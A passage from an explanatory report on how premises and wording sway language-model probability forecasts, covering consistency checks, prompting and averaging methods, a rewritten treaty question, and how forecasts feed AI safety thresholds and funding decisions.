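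This score detects some errors in small risks that the Brier score would miss. If one wording implies a risk of 1% and the other 5%, the trader's profit is 0.016, more than for 20% and 30%. But for 0.1% and 0.5%, the profit is only 0.0015, well below the threshold, although one risk is again five times the other. The shift in log-odds is therefore a better measure for risks as small as some estimates of human extinction.

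Models from 2024 often failed consistency checks. On questions from forecasting platforms, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks and 56% of the paraphrase checks, though some of those failures were ordinary noise.

Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that noise can explain a large part of such failures. Averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 reduced its squared negation error by 76%. Averaging would have removed 90% if the error had been entirely independent noise, so noise made up roughly 85% of it. With unlimited runs, the typical gap would shrink from 22 percentage points to about 8. For sets of mutually exclusive alternatives, averaging removed only 21% of the squared error, so most of that contradiction would remain however often the team repeated the questions.

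### Consistent forecasts and accurate forecasts

Paleka and colleagues compared consistency with accuracy across various models and prompting methods, using questions from forecasting platforms and questions generated from news articles. The table shows the correlation between the trader's profit and the Brier score. A high correlation means the less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

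| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditional, three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Exclusive parts | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The combined score was only slightly more informative than a test of general knowledge, whose error rate had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score. The conditional check was much more informative, but the highest correlation is probably partly due to luck, because there were few forecasters and many correlations.

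Some checks are more informative, plausibly because a forecaster can't pass them by answering 50% to everything. That strategy passes seven of the ten checks, including negation, paraphrase and total probability. It fails the two conditional checks and the one on exclusive parts. It fails one of the conditional checks, for example, because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%. These three checks had the highest correlations on the news questions. A model that hedges towards 50% can therefore do well on the easier checks without knowing much about the world.

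Newer evidence also links consistency with accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar ranked 15 models by the coherence of their share-price forecasts and by their Brier scores, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. Coherence clearly separated 101 of the 105 pairs of models, while the Brier score separated 32. But in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a small model to forecast made its negation score 46% worse, even though it reduced consistency violations by 15% overall.

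*LLM-as-a-Prophet* reports that calibration stays stable in most models when the prompt changes. But calibration and average accuracy can both stay stable even when forecasts on individual questions shift a lot, so a team should compare the forecasts from each wording question by question.

Consistency checks are valuable for forecasts of distant events because nobody has to wait for the outcome, though a perfectly consistent forecaster can still be badly wrong. Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 checks from questions that resolve by 2028, including whether the United States and Canada will adopt certain AI policies. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B to forecast a share's return on a single day two, five and ten years ahead. These forecasts were three to four times as incoherent as its forecasts of the next day's return.

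A contradiction between two forecasts also shows the minimum size of the error. If two wordings imply probabilities of 10% and 40% for the same event in 2050, at least one forecast is wrong by 15 percentage points or more, whatever the right probability is.

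## Which ways of asking reduce the effect?

The most dependable way to stop a premise from affecting a forecast is to leave it out of the prompt. Telling the model to ignore it often fails and sometimes backfires. Asking in several wordings and averaging the answers reduces the part of the effect that varies between wordings, but it requires more calls to the model. Researchers have tried some of these methods on real forecasting questions and others only on everyday decisions, opinions or arithmetic problems. They did not examine questions about AI separately in any of the tests.

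### Warnings and advice

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 prompts that each added a sentence of advice, using 100 ForecastBench questions and four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows how some of these additions changed the Brier score compared with a plain request for a probability. A negative change is an improvement, and the models' average scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.23.

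| Addition to the prompt | Change in Brier score | p before correction | p after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask in how many of 100 similar cases the event would happen | −0.014 | 0.010 | 0.13 |
| Start from the base rate, then adjust | −0.011 | 0.039 | 0.25 |
| Warn against overconfidence | 0.000 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Warn against anchoring | +0.001 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Warn against favouring round numbers | +0.011 | 0.036 | 0.25 |
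| Reason in explicit Bayesian steps | +0.030 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Propose five answers and pick the best | +0.033 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

With 37 comparisons, about two would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck, so Schoenegger and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. The benefit of base rates did not survive, but the harm from the last two prompts did. (The "before" values here follow from the paper's z-ratios. Its own list of uncorrected p-values appears to include the correction already, and its corrected list then applies it again. Applying it once is enough to remove the benefit.)

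A simpler analysis in the same paper did find a significant benefit from base rates after correction, an improvement of 0.016 with a p-value of 0.036. But it treated 390 forecasts as independent, although they came from four models answering the same 100 questions. An addition that helps one model on a question probably helps the others on that question too, so this analysis overstates the strength of the evidence.

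The warning against anchoring read, "Ensure that your prediction is not influenced by initial values or assumptions." No prompt contained a planted number, so this test can't establish whether the warning protects against one. The warning may, however, have pushed forecasts toward 50%. Forecasts made with it were on average 11.9 percentage points away from 50%, the smallest distance for any of the prompts, compared with 13.4 for the plain request. A base rate is also an initial value, so the warning may have led the models to discount useful information too.

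Advice about how to reason is also a premise. Asking for the base rate first lowered the average forecast from 45.3% to 42.8%. Asking this way could make forecasts of AI capabilities too low, as could Metaculus's advice to favour the status quo.

In a follow-up, Schoenegger and colleagues tried 18 longer prompts on six models, including the reasoning model o1. No prompt significantly improved accuracy after correction. One written by superforecasters made it significantly worse, by 0.023. It tells the model to think of two or three statements that would change the odds of the event, and to give new odds assuming each is true. The average forecast with this prompt was 50%, well above the usual level. Imagining those statements as true may have raised the final answer, though the experiment can't confirm that.

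Telling a model to disregard the asker's opinion is also unreliable. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) asked six models debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether video games make children smarter, and added a remark that leaned toward yes or no. The instruction "Do not let the user's premise influence your final answer" reduced the remark's effect in some models and increased it in others. The instruction helped least when the remark sounded most certain.

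A longer procedure worked much better. Bhalla and Gligorić showed the model ten worked examples and had it answer in five steps:

1. Say what the remark suggests.
2. Say what the answer would be if the remark had suggested the opposite.
3. Reason from general knowledge.
4. Say what the answer would be without the remark.
5. Give a final answer.

With the most confident remarks, Claude Opus 4.6 had said yes about 25 times as often when the remark leaned towards yes as when it leaned towards no. The procedure cut this ratio to 1.05. Claude Haiku 4.5 overcorrected, saying yes less than half as often when the remark leaned towards yes as when it leaned towards no. Comparing the procedure with the simple instruction isn't entirely fair to the instruction, because models given the instruction had to answer in one word, while the procedure let them write out their reasoning. A forecasting version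 of the procedure could ask for the probability under the opposite premise before the final one. This would make the answer longer but take only one call. The procedure hasn't been tested on probabilities of future events.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) proposes an easier way to reduce anchoring on a suggested number, which is to have the model restate the number before it answers. This reduced anchoring on all five items in the test, while giving the models more room to reason did not help. But restating increased anchoring in one model, DeepSeek-V3, and five items are too few to settle whether it helps, since all five would shift in the same direction one time in 16 even if it made no difference.

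### Several estimates in one answer

People can sometimes improve an estimate by making it twice and averaging, because some of their errors differ between attempts. A language model can give five estimates in a single answer, which costs less than five separate calls. However, it generates each one with the earlier ones in its context, so the errors are less likely to cancel out.

In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, An-Sheng Jhang planned 31,672 evaluation units, each usually one question asked under one set of conditions. The main experiments compared asking for one estimate with asking for five weighted estimates, on models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. One question described a keen birdwatcher and asked how likely he was to both drive a lorry for a living and belong to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol's single estimate was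 2%. Its five estimates ranged from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.9%.

The five-estimate format did not help consistently. Jhang fixed 45 tests in advance, not all of which compared the two formats, and set a minimum size for an effect to matter. Only one effect was reliably above that minimum, and it was harmful. The open model gpt-oss-120b was told that something had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Giving five estimates increased its average error by 10.7 percentage points, while Sonnet 5.5's error on the same task fell by 4.2 points.

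The anchoring results were just as mixed. When the prompt attributed the misleading number to a random-number generator, the small model Qwen3-8B almost copied it with a single estimate, for an anchoring index of 0.95. With five estimates, its index fell to 0.34, but that of gpt-oss-120b rose from 0.04 to 0.20. GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 had small indexes even with a single estimate, so the format could not reduce them much. GPT-6.1 Sol knew so many of the answers in a trial run that Jhang dropped it from the formal anchoring tests. The strongest models' resistance is therefore little evidence of how they handle forecasts, which have no known answer.

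In a later experiment, Jhang separated the effect of asking for weights from the effect of using them. He gave four other models, all smaller or less capable than GPT-6.1 Sol, problems with exact answers. Some required combining a base rate with new evidence, while others gave the same figures in a positive or a negative framing. The table shows the average errors and the average gap between the two framings, in percentage points.

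| Answer format | Error, base-rate problems | Error, framed problems | Gap between framings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.1 | 7.9 | 9.2 |
| One estimate after working through the arithmetic | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Several estimates | 7.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.5 | 2.1 | 4.0 |

Asking for weights raised the three figures by 2.8, 2.1 and 3.9 points. Taking an unweighted average of the same estimates changed the result by less than 0.1 points, so the increase came from requesting the weights, not from how Jhang combined the estimates. When requesting several estimates in one answer, it is better to ask for them without weights.

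Working through the arithmetic gave the best results on every measure, but only because these problems, unlike a forecast of an AI treaty, contain all the numbers needed for the answer. On the framed problems, using several weighted estimates instead of a single one reduced the error by 5.8 points on average, but most of that came from one model, Gemma 4, whose error fell by 31.5 points.

Jhang also tried replacing percentages with unusual scales, such as 0 to 13, to make it harder for models to repeat a percentage from the prompt. The share of responses that did so fell from 31% to 1%, but the average error rose by 6.8 points.

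### Asking both ways

A user can ask about an event and its negation in separate sessions and combine the two answers. Suppose a model gives 30% to a treaty "by 2030" and 82% to no treaty "by 2030", with the same resolution criteria in both prompts. The two answers add up to 112%, so at least one is wrong. There are two simple ways to combine them:

- Rescale them so that they add up to 100%. The probability of a treaty is then 30 / (30 + 82) = 27%.
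- Average them in log-odds. The second answer implies 18% for a treaty. The log-odds of 30% and 18% are −0.85 and −1.52, their average is −1.18, and that corresponds to 23%.

Whether to average the two answers or rescale them depends on what caused the disagreement. Suppose the model's real estimate for the treaty has log-odds L, but a tendency to agree with whatever the question proposes adds b to the log-odds of both answers. The model then gives L + b for the treaty and −L + b for no treaty. The second answer implies L − b for the treaty, so b cancels and the average is L. In the example, b is 0.33. Rescaling would be right if the model instead inflated both probabilities by the same factor, here 1.12.

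The choice of how to combine the two answers matters most for small risks. If a model gives a 2% chance of a catastrophe and a 99% chance of no catastrophe, its answers imply risks of 2% and 1%, a twofold difference. Rescaling gives 1.98%, which barely reflects the second answer, while averaging log-odds gives 1.4%. A plain average gives 1.5%, so it is also acceptable, and it still works when one of the answers is 0%.

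Both methods fail badly if the model overlooks the word "not". If it gives 10% to a treaty and 10% to no treaty, either method produces 50%, although the model's forecast for a treaty is probably 10%. Yoon and colleagues found that current models still make such mistakes with negated factual questions. A user should therefore check the sum of the two probabilities before combining them. A sum of 112% is an ordinary discrepancy, but 20% suggests that the model misread a question, and the user should reword the negated version and ask again.

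Answers to negated questions may also deserve less weight when they are averaged with answers to the originals. When Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5.1 forecast ForecastBench questions and their negations separately, it was less accurate on the negations, with a Brier score of 0.176 compared with 0.152 on the originals. How well an equal average of the two works on real forecasts is still an open question, because the closest published tests adjust larger sets of related forecasts.

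Asking both ways doubles the number of calls, but it makes sense to spread repeated calls across different wordings anyway. The previous section's invented figures were a standard deviation in log-odds of 0.30 between wordings and 0.50 between identical runs. With those figures, twenty runs of one wording give a typical error of √(0.30² + 0.50²/20) = 0.32, while two runs of each of ten wordings, also twenty calls, give √(0.30²/10 + 0.50²/20) = 0.15.

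This calculation leaves out any bias that all the wordings share, which averaging can't remove. If the right probability in the example were 10%, the combined forecast of 23% would still be too high by 1.0 in log-odds. The shared bias could come from an exaggeration in the training data, a set of one-sided news articles, or a phrase that appears in every version, such as "as the treaty talks gather pace". The model could then answer 23% and 77%, and checking that the answers sum to 100% would not reveal the bias.

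### Reconciling related forecasts

The same idea extends to larger sets of questions. Suppose a model gives a treaty before 2030 a 50% chance and a treaty before 2035 only 40%. These forecasts can't both be right, because the second period includes the first. The smallest correction sets both to 45%. That improves both forecasts if the right answers were 40% and 50%. But if they were 30% and 40%, the forecast for 2035 was already right and the correction makes it worse. Yuan and colleagues, who give a similar example about an election, therefore also use the reasoning behind each forecast, which might show that one forecast relied on a news report that another article had corrected.

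Their method works in four steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 writes related questions for each original question. They include its negation, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of questions in which each event implies the next. The average set has about seven questions, counting the original.
2. GPT-5.1 researches each question separately on the web and returns a probability, a brief explanation, arguments on both sides and the main uncertainties. The search excludes prediction markets and anything published after the forecast date.
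3. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reads all the questions, forecasts and explanations in a set. It then answers yes or no to each question.
4. The revised forecast is the probability the smaller model assigns to "yes", divided by its total for "yes" and "no".

Yuan and colleagues first train the smaller model on ForecastBench questions with known outcomes. The training gives about equal weight to three goals: a low Brier score on the original questions, agreement with the rules of probability, and keeping changes to GPT-5.1's forecasts small. The third goal discourages the model from discarding a good forecast just to make the set consistent.

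They tested the method on 1,587 questions from May to July 2026. The table compares it with simpler methods and with two altered versions of it. Each figure is the change from GPT-5.1's original forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements. The last three columns show violations of the rules for negations, sets of alternatives, and chains of events.

| Method | Brier score | Negation | Alternatives | Chains |
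|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −88.9% | −90.2% | −82.5% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −76.2% | −21.2% | −53.5% |
| Nearest consistent numbers | −2.8% | −100% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% | −100% |
| Full method, trained without the consistency goal | −9.7% | −52.4% | −66.6% | −37.4% |
| Trained model reads ten runs of the same question instead | −8.9% | −72.1% | −57.4% | −49.8% |

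Only the full method greatly improves both accuracy and consistency, but the last two rows show that its accuracy does not come from consistency. The Brier score was equally good when the model was trained without the consistency goal, and when it was given ten explanations of the same forecast instead of related questions. Most of the accuracy seems to come from a trained model judging which of several lines of reasoning are credible.

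Averaging ten runs is a reasonable substitute for the full method for someone who only wants accuracy. Its Brier score was slightly worse, but a difference that large could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Averaging also needs no training and no related questions. The full method uses about seven forecasts per question instead of ten, but it requires collecting resolved questions and training the smaller model. It is most useful when a reader needs several related forecasts that are consistent with each other, such as the chance of a treaty by each of four dates.

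Using the method to forecast distant AI events would require extrapolation, because the smaller model learned from questions that resolved within about a year. Also, if the original question presupposes rapid AI progress, the negation and alternatives written from it probably will too. The forecasts would then be consistent with each other but share the same mistake.

### Leaving the premise out

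A premise that the model never sees can't affect its answer. Asking the model to pretend it hasn't seen something works poorly by comparison, as Christian and Mazor (2026) found in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4.1 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. For each answer, they compared the log-odds of "yes" against "no" with the log-odds when those details were left out.

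| What GPT-4.1 received | Average distance from its blind answer |
|---|---|
| Race and gender, no further instruction | 3.85 |
| The same, with an instruction to ignore them | 4.64 |
| The same, asked what it would have said without knowing them | 9.24 |
| The same, followed by a version without them and an instruction to consider only that | 7.25 |

Telling the models to disregard race and gender partly reduced their systematic preference for some groups, but it moved individual answers further from those the models gave without these details. Starting a new session and leaving the details out removes that difference, because the prompt is then the same as in the comparison. Christian and Mazor also let the models send an edited question to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 did this only 24% of the time, and it left gendered pronouns in a third of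 the questions it sent. It is therefore safer for the user, or a program, to start the new session and check the edited text.

For a forecast about AI, this means removing the asker's opinion, job and purpose before the first estimate, along with indirect hints such as a reading list containing only articles by people who expect AGI soon. The principle is well supported, but Christian and Mazor tested it on decisions and opinions, not on probabilities of future events.

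The user should add other people's forecasts, such as prediction-market prices, after the model makes its own estimate, rather than leave them out altogether. Market prices were the most useful single input on market questions in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*. Alur and colleagues tested combining the price with their system's estimate on real forecasts. On heavily traded markets, the price was more accurate than their system, but the best mixture gave the system about a third of the weight and was more accurate than either. With that mixture, a model estimate of 10% and a market price of 4% give a combined forecast of 6%. On ForecastBench's market questions, where their system already beat the market, adding the price brought no improvement.

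Keeping outside forecasts away from the model takes some care. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's training data may include human forecasts, or that the model may find the current market price through a web search. Excluding prediction markets from the search, as Yuan and colleagues did, solves part of this problem, but the model can still read an article that quotes a famous AGI timeline. Most long-range AI questions also have no heavily traded market, so users can't learn from past results how to weight the forecasts and have to rely on judgement.

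The case for replacing "when will it happen?" with a full set of possible dates, including "never", rests on reasoning rather than experiments with language models. The list allows for the probability that the event doesn't happen, and the user can still calculate a median date. But the choice of periods can suggest which answers are normal. For example, splitting the 2030s into ten separate years while leaving the rest of the century as one period might pull probability towards the 2030s. Trying a second set of periods would show how much this matters.

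In Jhang's study, models gave probabilities for three options, exactly one of which was true. When the prompt told them to make the probabilities add up to 100%, their average error was 8.7 percentage points. Leaving out that instruction and rescaling the probabilities afterwards reduced the error to 7.4 points. Asking about each option in a separate call gave an error of 7.0 points, which was not detectably better than rescaling and took three times as many calls. The study used problems with known answers, but rescaling is so easy that it is worth doing for forecasts too.

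The case for stating conditions openly also rests mostly on reasoning. A prompt that says "assume governments don't restrict AI" may not produce a more accurate number, but readers can at least interpret it, unlike FutureSearch's ambiguous 7% for colds. The superforecasters' prompt produced poor results, which is a reason to decide first which conditions matter and then ask about each in a separate session, rather than have the model invent several while answering.

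### A loaded question, rewritten

Suppose somebody wants to ask: "Now that everyone can see how dangerous AI is, when will the US and China finally sign a treaty to slow it down? I'm guessing around 2030."

The opening asserts a change in public opinion that may not have happened. "When" and "finally" take the treaty for granted. The guess is both an anchor and a statement of what the asker believes, and "slow it down" could mean anything from a joint declaration to a ban. A better version starts with a definition and leaves out the rest:

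> A treaty counts if the governments of the United States and China both sign a written agreement that legally binds each of them to limit the computing power used to train AI systems. It counts from the date of the second signature, even if it never takes effect. What is the probability that they first sign such a treaty in each of these periods?
>
> - From today to the end of 2029
> - 2030 to 2034
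> - 2035 to 2049
> - 2050 to 2099
> - Not before 2100, or never

Four more prompts repeat the definition, each in a new session:

- "What is the probability that the two governments do not sign such a treaty by the end of 2034?"
- "What is the probability that an AI system causes an accident that kills at least a thousand people by the end of 2029?"
- "Suppose that such an accident happens by the end of 2029. What is the probability that the two governments sign such a treaty by the end of 2034?"
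- "Suppose that no such accident happens by the end of 2029. What is the probability that the two governments sign such a treaty by the end of 2034?"

The last three also need the same definition of an accident, including how directly an AI system has to cause the deaths. Running each of the five prompts ten times takes 50 calls.

In a hypothetical example, the average answers for the five periods, after rescaling, are 4%, 6%, 10%, 10% and 70%. The first two add up to a 10% chance of a treaty by the end of 2034. The model's answer to the negated question is 86%, which implies a 14% chance of a treaty, and averaging 10% and 14% in log-odds gives 12%. The model also puts the chance of the accident at 15%, and the chance of a treaty at 35% if the accident happens and 8% if it doesn't. These answers imply 0.15 × 35% + 0.85 × 8% ≈ 12%, which matches the average.

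The user should bring in outside forecasts only after that, and only if they are for the same event. FutureSearch's 1% and Preseen's 2.2% forecasts were for a treaty enforced by cryptographic checks, which is harder to achieve than the one defined here.

With the same probabilities, a model that accepted the original question's assumption would have answered "around 2042", because that is the median date if the two countries sign a treaty this century. The asker could not have told from that answer that the model assigned a 70% chance to no treaty before 2100.

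## How should strategy work use these forecasts?

Organisations that work on AI can use models' forecasts to choose grants, set research priorities, advise governments and decide when to tighten safety measures. If every fair wording of a question leads to the same decision, sensitivity to wording is no reason to delay it. If they lead to different decisions, the organisation needs better evidence or a plan that works whichever forecast is right.

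Few forecasting questions about AI have been very relevant to decisions, according to *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*. For example, one tournament asked how many papers on language processing would appear on a research website by 2030. A funder would learn more from asking whether a particular safety research agenda will succeed, or how the funder itself will later rate a grant. Alexander thinks that if models become good at forecasting AI, their forecasts could quickly be used in grantmaking and AI policy, because people in AI safety already take forecasts seriously.

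The research organisation Forethought has published several proposals for such uses. *Project ideas* (2024) suggests creating an organisation that uses AI to investigate important questions. In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden argues for showing AI companies and governments early on how good AI advice can be, so that they invest in it before making their most important decisions. He believes that most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from avoidable mistakes, and he would more than halve his estimate of the probability of a takeover if he knew people would have well-calibrated beliefs about it. *Design sketches* (2026) describes a tool that would answer questions about the future as easily as a search engine, and another that would explore the consequences of a possible action.

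### When the wording changes the decision

Suppose a hospital group can buy backup systems for $2 million. The systems would save $10 million if an AI-run cyberattack shuts down its hospitals before 2029, and nothing otherwise. If the probability of such an attack is p, the expected net gain in millions of dollars is 10p − 2, so the systems are worth buying if p is above 20%.

Suppose a group is deciding whether to buy some systems, and a model forecasts 12% under one wording of a question and 31% under an equivalent one. The purchase would lose $0.8 million on average at 12% and gain $1.1 million at 31%, so the forecast doesn't settle the choice. The break-even point is 20%. If the forecasts had ranged from 25% to 40%, the group should buy the systems whichever wording it prefers. The range's position relative to the break-even point matters more than its width, so a range of 30% to 80%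 would settle the choice even though a range of 18% to 22% would not.

Averaging the answers doesn't help much here. The plain average of 12% and 31% is 21.5%, which favours buying, while the average in log-odds is 19.8%, which very slightly favours not buying. Both methods are defensible, so the choice between them would decide whether the group buys.

The group could look for better evidence instead. Suppose 12% and 31% are equally likely to be right. Buying the systems now would gain $0.15 million on average. If the group could first find out which number was right, it would buy only if that number was 31%. Its average gain would then be half of $1.1 million, or $0.55 million, so finding out is worth up to $0.4 million. A security audit might provide the answer, but running the same model again probably won't.

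The 20% threshold is also an estimate. If the systems would save only $6 million, the threshold would rise to 33%, and even the range of 25% to 40% would no longer settle the choice. And a settled choice can still be wrong, because all the wordings may share an error. (A funder who only needs to rank grants is in a better position, since a premise can shift every forecast and leave their order almost unchanged.)

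### A safety threshold that depends on a forecast

AI companies can write forecasts into their safety rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for automating AI research, which the company can meet in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI. The second way also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

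On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A document dated the day before said that the company's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

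Companies have good reason to act on expectations of faster progress. Benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is done, so a company that waits for them may strengthen its safeguards too late. But acting on expectations makes the rule depend on what "expect" means.

Suppose a forecaster's median estimate is that progress is 1.97 times as fast as the baseline, with a 5% chance of being below about 1.3 times and a 5% chance of being above about 3 times. If the logarithm of the speed follows a bell curve, the chance of at least a doubling is 48%, and the average speed is 2.03 times the baseline. The average is higher than the median because the range extends further above the median than below it.

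| Possible meaning of "expect a doubling" | Forecast | Threshold met? |
|---|---|---|
| A doubling is plausible | 48% chance | Yes |
| A doubling is more likely than not | 48% chance | No |
| The average forecast is at least a doubling | 2.03 times | Yes |

These numbers are close to the real ones. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in a private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had in mid-July might plausibly have crossed the threshold, but most of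 the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they hadn't. People who agreed on the evidence could therefore have disagreed about whether the threshold had been crossed just because they read one verb differently.

The definition also gives no date by which the doubling has to happen, and someone could expect it within two years but not within three months. The rate of progress is also easy to confuse with researchers' productivity. In the policy's example, a normal year brings progress equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, so a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Doubling productivity might achieve much less, because research also needs other inputs. A language model asked whether AI will "double the speed of research at Anthropic" could answer any of these questions.

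Outsiders can't check which question Anthropic answered. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Zinner, the redactions covered forecasts for future models, and the filing doesn't say which models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects or when. The policy attaches plans to the threshold, including logging all critical AI development and having AI search the logs for security threats. It also promises reports with at least one outside reviewer. But GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of an earlier version of the policy, notes that such reports rely largely on the company's own account.

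A better rule would specify the measure, the period and the probability. For example, a company could promise to apply certain safeguards if there is at least a 20% chance that capabilities will improve at twice the baseline rate during 2027. The company would derive the 20% from costs and benefits, as the hospital group did, and publish the exact question before anyone answered it. Anthropic describes its decision as its own judgement rather than a language model's forecast, but a company that used a model would need such a rule just as much.

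### What the models offer, and where they may fail

The strongest practical argument for using AI forecasters is their low cost and speed. According to Alexander, a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while FutureSearch produces a forecast for $8 in five minutes. A funder could get forecasts for 50 grant applications for $400, or for all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no conditions for about $8,200. Unlike traders on a prediction market, AI forecasters have no money at stake, so they have no reason to exploit a loophole in the question. On questions that resolve within months, the best systems now roughly match professional forecasters.

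AI forecasts that match professionals' accuracy still leave a lot of uncertainty. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) describes ForecastBench's index, which gives a perfect forecaster 100 and someone who always answers 50% a score of 50. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9 and the best AI system 68.8. A forecaster could get the superforecasters' score by giving a 68.9% chance to everything that happened and 31.1% to everything that didn't.

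The evidence about long-range forecasts is thinner and less consistent. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* cites research by Tetlock in which experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead. It also cites a later study in which experts earned a good Brier score of 0.07 when forecasting slow-moving features of world politics 25 years ahead. Good scores are easier to get when the thing being forecast rarely changes, and people mostly ask about AI because they expect change.

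Judging forecasters by short-range results can reward them for ignoring unlikely catastrophes. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year. Until the first one happens, a forecaster who always says 0% will have a better record than one who says 2%, and there is an 82% chance that none happens in ten years. Training a model on recent outcomes could teach it to ignore such risks too.

Developers will also find it harder to correct these errors than errors in code. Finnveden points out that people who build technology usually get clear feedback on whether it works, whereas forecasting and strategy depend on messier information and are more vulnerable to political bias. Finnveden suggests training capable models only on old data, so that researchers can test their long-range forecasts against events that have already happened. Finnveden also suggests that independent evaluators measure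 how often a model contradicts itself in different contexts or with different audiences, which would directly test premise sensitivity.

### The treaty forecasts

FutureSearch put the chance of a US-China treaty with cryptographic checks at 1%, and Preseen put it at 2.2%. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had a personal interest in the treaty because his movement had recently put its money and energy into achieving it. He disregarded both forecasts because he thought the question was too unlike those that AI forecasters are known to be good at. He added that AI experts, including many safety advocates, had beaten superforecasters at predicting the future of AI. He admitted that disregarding the forecasts was "a bad look", since he had just been writing about how stubbornly other people would reject AI forecasts.

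Forecasting systems may be less reliable on unfamiliar questions, such as whether countries will agree to a treaty restricting data centres. Their reputation rests on forecasts of events such as elections and wars within the next year, and there has never been a data centre treaty like this. A forecaster has to choose a reference class, a set of past cases to learn from, and the choice is difficult. The treaty looks possible when compared with nuclear arms agreements between rival superpowers, but much less likely when compared with attempts to restrain a profitable technology during a race to develop it.

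The experts' record is a weaker reason to trust them. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, points out that people who forecast AI well have mostly done so on technical questions. In Daniel Kokotajlo's well-known set of predictions, *What 2026 Looks Like*, the technical forecasts held up but most of those about politics, geopolitics and culture did not. A forecast about a treaty between two governments is geopolitical, so success at predicting what chatbots will be able to do is little reason to trust the same people about it.

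A good reason to distrust a forecast doesn't show that the forecast is too low. If language models are unreliable about treaties, the real chance of a treaty could be 0.1% as easily as 10%, unless there is evidence about the direction of the error. The models' tendency to underestimate AI progress isn't such evidence, because faster progress could either frighten governments into a treaty or convince them that slowing down is too risky.

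Strategists who distrust a forecast should also usually give it less weight rather than none. Suppose a campaigner thinks the treaty has a 15% chance and the models' forecast is 1.5%. If the campaigner gives the models a quarter of the weight, averaging in log-odds, the estimate falls to about 9%. Staying at 15% treats the models as uninformative, which is hard to justify when they match professionals on other geopolitical questions.

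Imagining the opposite answer helps to detect motivated reasoning. If the campaign would have quoted a forecast of 40% in its next appeal for donations, the unfamiliarity of the question isn't its real reason for rejecting 1%. A sincere objection should apply equally to welcome forecasts, and ideally the person should have written it down before seeing the number. Alexander's candour makes his reasoning easier to judge, but he doesn't report having done this.

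Accepting the 1% forecast wouldn't necessarily mean abandoning the campaign, because the campaign's value depends on how much it raises the chance of a treaty. If a $20 million campaign raises that chance from 1% to 1.5%, it is worth funding as long as the treaty is worth more than $4 billion. A treaty that substantially reduced the risk of a global catastrophe would be worth much more than that.

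The starting probability still matters. Raising a 1% chance to 1.5% shifts the log-odds by 0.41. The same shift would raise a 20% chance to 27%, a gain about 15 times as large in percentage points. If campaigning shifts the log-odds by roughly a fixed amount, campaigners should usually prefer goals that already have a reasonable chance, unless the less likely goal is far more valuable. They should therefore ask for two forecasts, one with the campaign and one without it. The question, as Alexander reports it, includes neither a campaign nor a deadline.

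Forecasts can also affect the outcomes they predict. Harford warns that predictions are often attempts to shape the future. If donors read that the treaty has a 1% chance and withdraw their support, the treaty becomes less likely, and the forecast will seem more accurate than it was when it was made.

### When models agree

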